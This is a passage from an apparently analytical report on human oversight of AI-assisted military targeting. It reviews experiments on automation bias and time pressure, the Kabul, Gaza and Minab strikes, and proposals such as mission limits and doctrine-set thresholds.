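The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may have come from their training, but they also differed from the civilians in other ways. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, which is about what guessing would give. People who are good at a task have better reason to keep their own answers, and five practice rounds are too few to adjust for skill precisely. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

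The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines, because every round with advice had a time limit. The only untimed rounds were for practice and included no advice. It is therefore unclear whether the cadets would have caught more errors if they had had a minute to look.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their article, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026. The security researcher Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

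*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program. The gap was especially large when the strike was likely to cause a lot of harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming accepted wisdom without evidence, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

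Unlike the drone simulation, the experiments are a proper test of algorithm aversion because they compared a machine with a human source. The two results are compatible, since a person can trust a program far more than is warranted and still trust an intelligence officer more.

A difference in how often personnel approve strikes proposed by a program and by officers does not show which source they judged correctly. If the program makes more mistakes than officers do, personnel should approve fewer of its strikes, which means setting a higher response criterion for its proposals. Whether this improves on the program's decisions depends on how many of the refused strikes were wrong, which the difference in approval does not measure.

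The same difficulty affects the result on explanations. When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and machine disappeared, which the abstract describes as reducing aversion and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation can help a reviewer see that a recommendation rests on weak evidence, but it can also make a weak recommendation sound convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning from an AI made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passage had no clear effect. If soldiers approve more strikes after reading an explanation, the extra strikes could be justified, mistaken or a mixture of both.

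Personnel with a stronger desire for revenge approved more strikes, according to one reader's notes under Schneier's post. Another reader wondered whether people act differently when they know researchers are watching, since press reports from Gaza described officers approving targets in as little as 20 seconds.

### Deadlines when advice comes first or second

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time that people had to review the advice. Members of the public solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. The best medicine earned one point, a second-best medicine half a point and a wrong one nothing. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one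 20% and a wrong one 20%, so by itself it would have averaged 0.70 points per puzzle.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their mind. Half of each group also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that gave 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red when the time ran out. People could still answer after that, but the researchers considered the pressure fairly strong. In the table, "bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people ended up agreeing with.

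| Help from the AI | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice with the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Advice after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure made people follow much more of the bad advice when they saw the advice from the start. The increase was smaller and only marginal when they answered before seeing it. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure, and the gain in score was too small to be reliable.

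Scores fell much less than the rise in over-reliance would suggest. The timers lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle when people worked without the AI, but by only 0.03 when they had it. Under time pressure, people lost some points by accepting bad advice, but good advice also prevented mistakes they would have made alone, so relying on the AI was partly a sensible response to having less time.

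On average, people with AI help also scored above the AI's own 0.70, even with the timers. The half of participants who followed bad advice least did reliably better than the AI alone, while the other half mostly did not. People who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, but standard personality questions did not reliably predict who they would be. An organisation choosing overseers would therefore learn more from a trial run with planted errors than from a personality questionnaire.

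In an earlier experiment, the team had switched the timers on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. When the advice came with the puzzle, the share of bad advice they followed rose only from 51% with the timers off to 56% with them on, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The difference may have been small partly because people kept hurrying after the timers were switched off. If overseers do the same, they may not return to careful checking in a quiet hour after a busy one.

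Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to look before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider afterwards usually reduced it. These results would make sense if people under a deadline tend to keep the answer they start with. People who see the AI's advice first would then have too little time to move away from it, while those who answer first would have too little time to change their minds. The order in which an overseer sees the evidence and the AI's advice may therefore matter most when time is short.

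### Weight of advice among pathologists

Experts doing a real task show a similar but smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

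When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice as well as whether they accept it. The **weight of advice** is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 20% and 1 if they had moved to 40%.

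Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. In the example it again gives 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.017). The change is modest, since if the AI's estimate is 20 percentage points from the pathologist's own, a rise of 0.06 moves the final answer about one point closer to the AI's.

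The variant can count movement away from the AI's advice as movement toward it. For example, a pathologist who moves away from the advice by changing an estimate from 20% to 10% gets a weight of −0.5 on the original measure but 0.25 on the variant. Experts also vary when they judge the same image twice, and nobody in this experiment repeated the task without the AI. Some of the apparent reliance may therefore be ordinary variation, and the increase under time pressure may partly reflect less consistent estimates. In a separate statistical analysis that accounts for the direction of movement, the AI's advice also had more weight under the countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without it). This supports the finding, though hurried first estimates could affect this analysis too.

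The AI reduced pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they were unhurried, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But some laboratory tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and the advice did slightly more harm than good when pathologists judged whether a sample met that threshold. In 67 of 560 judgments, they moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong.

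By the paper's measure, automation bias occurred in 38 cases, about 7% of all judgments, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases that difference could be chance. People with more years of experience gave the AI less weight.

Together, these experiments suggest that deadlines usually make people rely more on advice already on the screen, though how much more depends on the task. *Offloading Score* (2026) lists seven studies in which time pressure made people rely more on outside tools and calls the evidence robust. That is a little too strong, since Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

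### Why the studies disagree

How easily reviewers could check the advice probably explains much of the difference. The drone simulation and the aircraft task can be compared by the share of all wrong advice that was followed by a switch to a wrong answer. That share was about 38% in the first drone experiment, 18% among the civilians who identified aircraft and 8% among the cadets. People in the drone task could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, while people in the aircraft task had a guide to compare with the picture. The alien puzzles were between these two in difficulty of checking, because all the evidence was on the screen but took more than a minute to work through. A deadline does most harm in tasks like these, where checking is possible but slow.

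Expertise seems to help as well. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI than newer ones, and cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians. But most research on this subject involves people with no expertise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Cadets are not experienced targeting officers either, so the participants in the Israeli experiments are the closest of these to the people who would do the work.

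About half of the advice was wrong in the drone and aircraft tasks, and 40% was wrong or second-best in the alien puzzles. Militaries would be unlikely to field a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate how readily an overseer would accept an error from a machine that is nearly always right. Testing this directly would be slow, because if the advice were wrong 2% of the time, 236 cadets doing ten rounds each would see only about 47 errors in total.

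Stakes are a less convincing explanation. The Israeli personnel became more wary of the program as the expected harm to civilians rose, which fits other research on high-stakes decisions. Yet participants in the drone simulation had just been reminded that children might die, and most still deferred to the robot. They were slower to abandon a judgment that the target was civilian, which showed some caution about killing. Higher stakes may make people more reluctant to attack, whoever gives the advice, and this reluctance may look like distrust of machines when a machine recommends the attack.

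The later studies make it unreasonable to assume, from the 2024 drone simulation, that military reviewers will simply approve whatever a machine recommends. Reviewers may still miss the machine's errors, and rejecting more of its advice helps only if the rejected advice is wrong.

### The missing experiment on fear

No one in these experiments was in physical danger. The cadets risked losing a few bonus points, and the pathologists had nothing at stake. Participants in the dispatch experiment described earlier, the closest research on shooting, were not in danger either.

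Fear could change how people respond to a machine without changing how much they trust it. If fear lowered an overseer's response criterion, as the air cannon seems to have done for the Dutch officers, the overseer would approve more of the machine's proposed attacks and more often overrule its advice to hold fire. The first change would look like automation bias and the second like algorithm aversion.

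Researchers could test whether fear changes how much officers trust a machine by adding a machine's verdict to the Dutch video test. Each suspect would appear with a "threat" or "no threat" label that is wrong in a known share of cases, and officers would take the test with the cannon on and with it off. If fear makes officers defer to machines, they should follow both labels more often when the cannon is on. If fear only makes them more likely to shoot, they should follow the "threat" label more often and the "no threat" label less.

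## Strikes decided away from danger: Kabul, Gaza and Minab

Three recent cases suggest that moving the decision to a desk does not prevent most wrongful attacks, as it should if fear for one's own life were their main cause. An American drone killed a family in Kabul in 2021, Israeli officers reportedly approved targets in Gaza after a few seconds' thought, and an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026. The people who approved these attacks were looking at screens and files, and nobody was shooting at them. Like the air-defence accidents, these cases cannot be used to estimate how often such decisions are right, but they show which problems remain when the people deciding are not in danger.

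### Kabul: eight hours of watching

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. Commanders expected another attack, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, a white Corolla stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State, and American drones then followed it around the city for about eight hours. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave this account to reporters in September 2021.

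The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching saw men load containers into the car and suspected explosives, but journalists later established that the containers held water. Soon after Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile at the car. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the United States later called it a "tragic mistake" (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

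Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication between the strike team and its supporting units, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though he stressed that the child was easy to miss unless one was looking for one.

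The crew of the *Vincennes* had a few minutes to identify an airliner, and the Americans in Kabul had most of a day to identify a car, but both groups interpreted what they saw as signs of an attack they expected. Extra time does not help much if people take everything they see as support for their first guess. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of carrying a bomb, and its driver does six things that an aid worker is just as likely to do as a bomber. These actions should leave the chance at 2%. If the watchers treat each one as twice as likely to come from a bomber, their estimate will rise to 57%, even though the longer surveillance has told them nothing new about whether the car carries a bomb.

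The final decision was much more hurried than the surveillance, because the team thought a bomb might soon leave for the airport. This deadline, which seemed to be set by the enemy, existed only if the identification was right. Mistaking Ahmadi for a bomber therefore also made it seem dangerous to keep checking.

Distance did not remove the reason to fire early either. The drone's crew risked nothing by waiting, but troops at the airport could have died if the car had been a bomb and the crew had held fire. The harm from a miss therefore still counted heavily in the formula for the best cut-off, and a bombing three days earlier had shown what a miss could look like. Remote decision-makers are not personally endangered by a miss, but they may still feel responsible for colleagues who are.

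### Gaza: the claim of 20 seconds

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel made heavy use of decision-support systems to find targets in Gaza. One, known as the Gospel, mainly proposes buildings, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. The most widely repeated claim about them comes from unnamed military sources who spoke to the news outlets +972 and Local Call. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises their accounts. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person Lavender had marked was a man. The outlets also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

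According to one source, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Officers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and they had no time to study each one.

In a statement to journalists in April 2024, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently before an attack.

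Kahn and colleagues also doubt that officers had only seconds to decide. In a footnote, they call these reports "likely incorrect" and cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence commanders required before an attack, under the army's rules of engagement.

The two explanations could both be true, since commanders could have accepted weak evidence and also left officers little time to examine it, but they are different failures. If commanders decided that a moderate probability of being a militant was enough, they lowered the response criterion for the whole army, and an officer who spent an hour on each file would still have approved many of the same people. If officers had only 20 seconds per file, they could have approved people who did not meet even the commanders' standard.

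It is reasonably well established that Israel used software to help produce large numbers of targets. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of his own work, which may be accurate for him but not typical. Nobody has published how long officers usually spent on each proposal or what share they refused. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of these systems "alleged" but argue that the reported circumstances are enough to show a breach of the legal duty to take precautions. That conclusion is only as strong as the reports, which are disputed on how much checking took place.

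Suppose, though, that the account is right and Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If five of the 100 are women, an officer who checks only the target's sex will catch those five and let the other 95 through. The officer would also hardly ever reject a correct target, because nearly all the militants were men. With a catch rate of 5% and a wrongful override rate close to zero, the check would pass the test of improving on the machine alone, but that is little evidence that the check is good enough.

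Spending longer on the same file would raise the catch rate only if the file contained evidence the software had misread or ignored. Officers also had a reason not to check too closely. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, an officer who overrides the system may take the blame if the override proves wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. This works much like a penalty for misses, and it can lower the criterion even when officers are not afraid for their own safety.

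### Minab: an old entry in a target database

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake, according to The New York Times (2026).

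The number of dead remains uncertain. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The same media had earlier reported at least 175 dead, while Michigan Public (2026) carried a report of at least 165 civilians killed. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with labels on body bags and caskets. A UN fact-finding mission asked to visit the site but did not get permission, according to The Jerusalem Post.

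The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* describes satellite pictures showing a wall between the school building and the base by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. But CENTCOM officers worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the New York Times report that Human Rights Watch summarises.

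The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

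An analyst caught this error seven years before the strike, but the discovery had no effect because the analyst's tool and the target list were separate systems. Repeated reviews add little when they rely on the same source. If three reviewers work from separate evidence and each catches half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past all three. But the second and third reviewers may add nothing if all three start from the same wrong entry and look for no other evidence.

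Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, three years after the wall and the entrances were in place. If that date is right, the reviewers could have seen the changes in the picture they had. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that they may have missed them because a reviewer who believes a compound is a naval base, and has no earlier picture to compare, has little reason to wonder about a wall.

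CNN later reported a second failure, which is harder to excuse. Three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

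Commanders never saw the analyst's note, which contained the decisive fact. They did receive these warnings, which indicated only that information was old. If CNN's sources are right, commanders set aside a correct warning from a computer system, which is the opposite of what people fear from automation bias. How unreasonable this was depends partly on how common the warnings were. If most entries for Iran carried one, the warnings would have been little help in choosing which entries to check first, and much of the target list would have needed work before the war began.

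At Minab, the file lacked the decisive information, the reviewers expected a military site, and commanders reportedly chose not to spend time on the one signal that could have led them to look again. A person who spoke to The Washington Post said the number of targets could also have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at CENTCOM.

### The evidence on AI's role

American forces used Maven, the targeting software described earlier, on a large scale in Iran. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that it ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The Decoder, the combined system proposed roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders could request lists of a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, and click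 on a screen to assign a unit to attack each one.

The most direct evidence that AI was involved at Minab is a sentence in Klare's article. He writes that a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". Other accounts of the preliminary findings mention the outdated data but not this claim. Klare also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

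Albergotti argues that AI did not play a role in the strike. His sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, say that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance and kept on a list that people had built over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base had a fixed address. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search would have found the school.

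His headline goes further than this evidence supports. Much of the evidence describes normal practice, and the reporting on bypassed warnings, published four months later, suggests that normal practice may not have been followed. It is also unclear whether CENTCOM used an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Planners added hundreds of targets in the weeks before the war, and The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

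The false belief that the building was military almost certainly came from people and an old database, not from Maven. It is still unclear whether the software moved the entry up the list or made it look more current than it was. A program that uses a wrong entry will repeat the error, however good its analysis is. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told The Washington Post that the biggest challenge is feeding such models current and accurate data.

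Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the Maven software identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. These figures do not settle the question, because they are old and measure how well objects are recognised in images, whereas the mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for.

AI may have mattered more by increasing the number of targets commanders could attack. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day, according to The Washington Post. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Even if 999 in every 1,000 of those targets had been correct, 13 would have been wrong. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A person probably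 made the final decision to strike the school too, since American practice requires human approval of each target, usually by a three-star commander.

### The unpublished investigation

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school. Within a week it had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, according to Cohen's sources, who called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the separate investigation replaced the third stage.

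That investigation was assigned to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM then kept. The official told Cohen that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. In a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators asked for the full report by 20 July. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the report. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

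In mid-October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had already been almost finished for months. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the military admitted its mistake within three weeks, and the inspector general presented his findings in just over two months.

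Most of what is known about Minab therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own agency to another. The DIA kept the database and CENTCOM approved the strikes, so each has a reason to stress the other's role. The secrecy may also have hindered commanders who were still attacking Iran. Cohen's sources said that interviews with those involved in the strike could have helped these commanders avoid similar errors, but that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews.

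### Deadlines set by the enemy and deadlines set by the attacker

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, so the shortage is inherent. It was also inherent for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because a real missile would have reached them in about a minute. In Gaza, according to the disputed account, superiors induced the shortage because they wanted people to keep up with the software.

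Faster software does not necessarily relieve an inherent shortage of time. If a program detects a launch five minutes sooner, but officers need six minutes to verify the detection, they lose a minute. An organisation can end an induced shortage, however, by attacking fewer targets or assigning more people to check them. The table shows how much work it would take to recheck 1,000 targets, roughly the number Maven reportedly proposed on the first day in Iran. It assumes an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week.

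| Time spent on each target | Total work | Analysts needed to finish in a day | Analysts needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 8,000 hours | 1,000 | 200 |

Comparing a recent satellite picture with an old one and searching for the address online might take an hour per target. At that rate, 25 analysts could have rechecked the whole first-day list in the week before the war. The United States and Israel decided when the war would start and, according to the Israeli army, had already spent "thousands of hours" preparing targets. The two countries therefore largely created the rush that reportedly led commanders to bypass the warnings.

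A shortage of skilled staff may have been the tighter limit. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. According to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had failed to carry out its programme for reducing civilian harm. These shortages were years old by the time of the strike, but it was still a choice to set a pace too fast for the available staff to carry out checks.

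One argument for a fast pace is that hitting many targets at once can stop an enemy from recovering or striking back, and people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the system had reduced Iran's ability to do so. Another is that a slower campaign might lead to deaths among the attacker's own forces, or among civilians in cities within range of Iranian missiles. Once the war had begun, Iran did impose some of the deadlines, because a mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes.

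That reasoning applies much less to a building. The base at Minab had stood in the same place for well over a decade, and nobody has offered evidence that it was about to be used in an attack that morning. If commanders had held that one target back for a day, analysts could have compared the pictures while the strikes on launchers went ahead.

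## Oversight designs compared

The air-defence accidents and the recent air strikes involved different combinations of danger, haste and workload. The table's entries for Gaza come from a few disputed accounts.

| Case | Danger to those deciding | Time to decide | Workload | Independent information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | High, during a gun battle | Under five minutes | Heavy | Little, and the crew misread correct data | 290 killed |
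| *Sides*, 1988 | Lower, 18 miles away | Similar | Lighter | Knowledge of local flights and the F-14's limits | Held fire |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | High, as the crew believed | About a minute | Light until the alarm | Almost none | Two killed |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | High, as the crew believed | Short | Light until the alarm | Little | One killed |
| Kabul, 2021 | None to the drone's crew | Eight hours, then a rush | One car | Live video, which the watchers took as confirmation | Ten killed |
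| Gaza, from 2023 | None | 20 seconds per target, by one account | Up to 100 new targets a day, by one account | Disputed | No published count of errors caught |
| Minab, 2026 | None | Weeks, then a reported rush | About 1,000 proposed targets on the first day | Existed, but never reached commanders | School hit, more than 160 reported dead |

In most of the wrongful attacks, there was evidence against attacking. It was on other consoles in the *Vincennes*, in the Kabul video and in an analyst's note about Minab. This evidence either never reached the person deciding or did not change the decision. The F/A-18 case is an exception because the director whose order released the missile had not decided to attack anything.

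The cases differ most in how much danger people faced and how long they had to decide. People made fatal mistakes in a gun battle but also at a desk, and after eight hours as well as after one minute. A wrongful attack can therefore happen without fear or without time pressure, though both may make one more likely. The two ships in 1988 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because both captains were watching the same aircraft. The captain who had less to fear and fewer demands on him judged it correctly.

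### Who should make the final decision

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until a suspect's intentions are clear, even if the suspect then destroys it. It would also feel no anger or wish for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or their property. He also thinks engineers could build robots that avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the *Vincennes*. As a safeguard, he proposes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks its programmed rules. Arkin doesn't expect such machines to be perfect, only better than people, and he has supported a moratorium on using them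 until they meet that standard.

Arkin's robot can require more evidence before using force because, if it misses a threat, only a machine is lost. This argument is good for an uncrewed vehicle searching a street by itself but much weaker for air defence, where a missed threat can sink a ship full of people. Heller (2023) supports Arkin's side on different grounds, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. The Dutch and Canadian police experiments suggest that Heller is right about that.

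But removing fear would prevent only some of the errors. The Dutch officers shot 12% of surrendering suspects with the cannon off, which is two-thirds of the rate with it on. A machine without fear also applies whatever cut-off for firing its owners choose. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine around 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area. By this account, nobody had designed the drones to hold fire when a target was uncertain.

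There is also little evidence yet that AI will spare civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm, although that software supported human decisions and did not replace them. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide have involved systematic violence, so an absence of passion does not guarantee restraint. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) objects that, however few errors a machine makes, war changes morally when the machine takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgment.

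Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping a human decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

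Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if a machine had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but he wants machines only to inform the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little ambiguity. On a wrecked street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that telling which requires an understanding of intent and context that more data and computing power will not provide.

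Ramos's story fits this view poorly, because a skilled leader with several sources still got it wrong. The sources may also have been less independent than they seemed. If the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts, they would have expected an enemy when something moved. The Patriot accidents also suggest that the sky is less orderly than Ramos allows. Researchers could test his prediction about what computers will never do by giving soldiers and software the same street scenes and counting both kinds of error. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on the result, since only a person could have accepted the blame as he did.

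Santoro (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks militaries should not look to a last-second human override for control. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a soldier must judge a white van that appears by weak cues such as its timing and movements. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and that if the soldier is relying on tired intuition, the power to override adds little. He responds to the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a lone operator under pressure would also struggle with a new situation.

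Santoro argues that commanders should settle beforehand, as a matter of doctrine and law, how many missed threats to accept for each wrongful attack. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess individual shots. Responsibility would extend to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind the system, depending on whether each had made an honest mistake or been negligent.

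Santoro is right that the balance between the two errors should not depend on who is frightened that day. But setting that balance determines only the response criterion. A system that is poor at telling threats from harmless vehicles will still attack harmless vans, whatever criterion its designers choose. Designers also make mistakes. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile also matched a Tornado jet coming in to land. An operator watching for drift would have had little warning, because the first sign of trouble was the crew's death. At Minab, people made the mistake earlier in the process, where Santoro wants most of the control to be.

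His case against overrides is strongest for an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator with separate information and a minute to use it is much better placed. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants American policy to define human judgment across the whole engagement rather than focus on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. That would allow both limits set in advance and a late check where one can help.

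### Mission limits and remote operation

Mission limits restrict how many mistakes a weapon can make, even if nobody is alert. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons, includes limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. If a weapon chooses wrongly one time in ten and may attack only five times before someone renews its permission, it will make an average of 0.5 wrongful attacks when it uses all five, and never more than five. People can also set these limits when they are calm and have time to think.

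The evidence for mission limits comes from accidents rather than experiments. British investigators of the Tornado shootdown thought that Patriot's criteria for classifying targets should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have. If mission limits fail, it will probably be because conditions changed after someone set them. Confining a drone to one square kilometre protects civilians only while they stay out of that area, and a list of military buildings protects them only while it is accurate. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, adds the legal objection that civilians lose protection only while they are taking part in the fighting, which nobody can judge before the mission begins.

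Remote operation removes the danger to the operator. The benefit could be considerable, since the threat of being hit raised wrongful shots by half among the Dutch officers. However, that experiment did not compare remote and exposed overseers of the same machine. An operator at a desk may still fear for colleagues, as the Kabul strike showed. Distance can also limit what the operator can learn, because a drone's crew cannot call out to a driver and wait for an answer. If the link fails, the operator cannot intervene.

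### Judging first, with separate evidence

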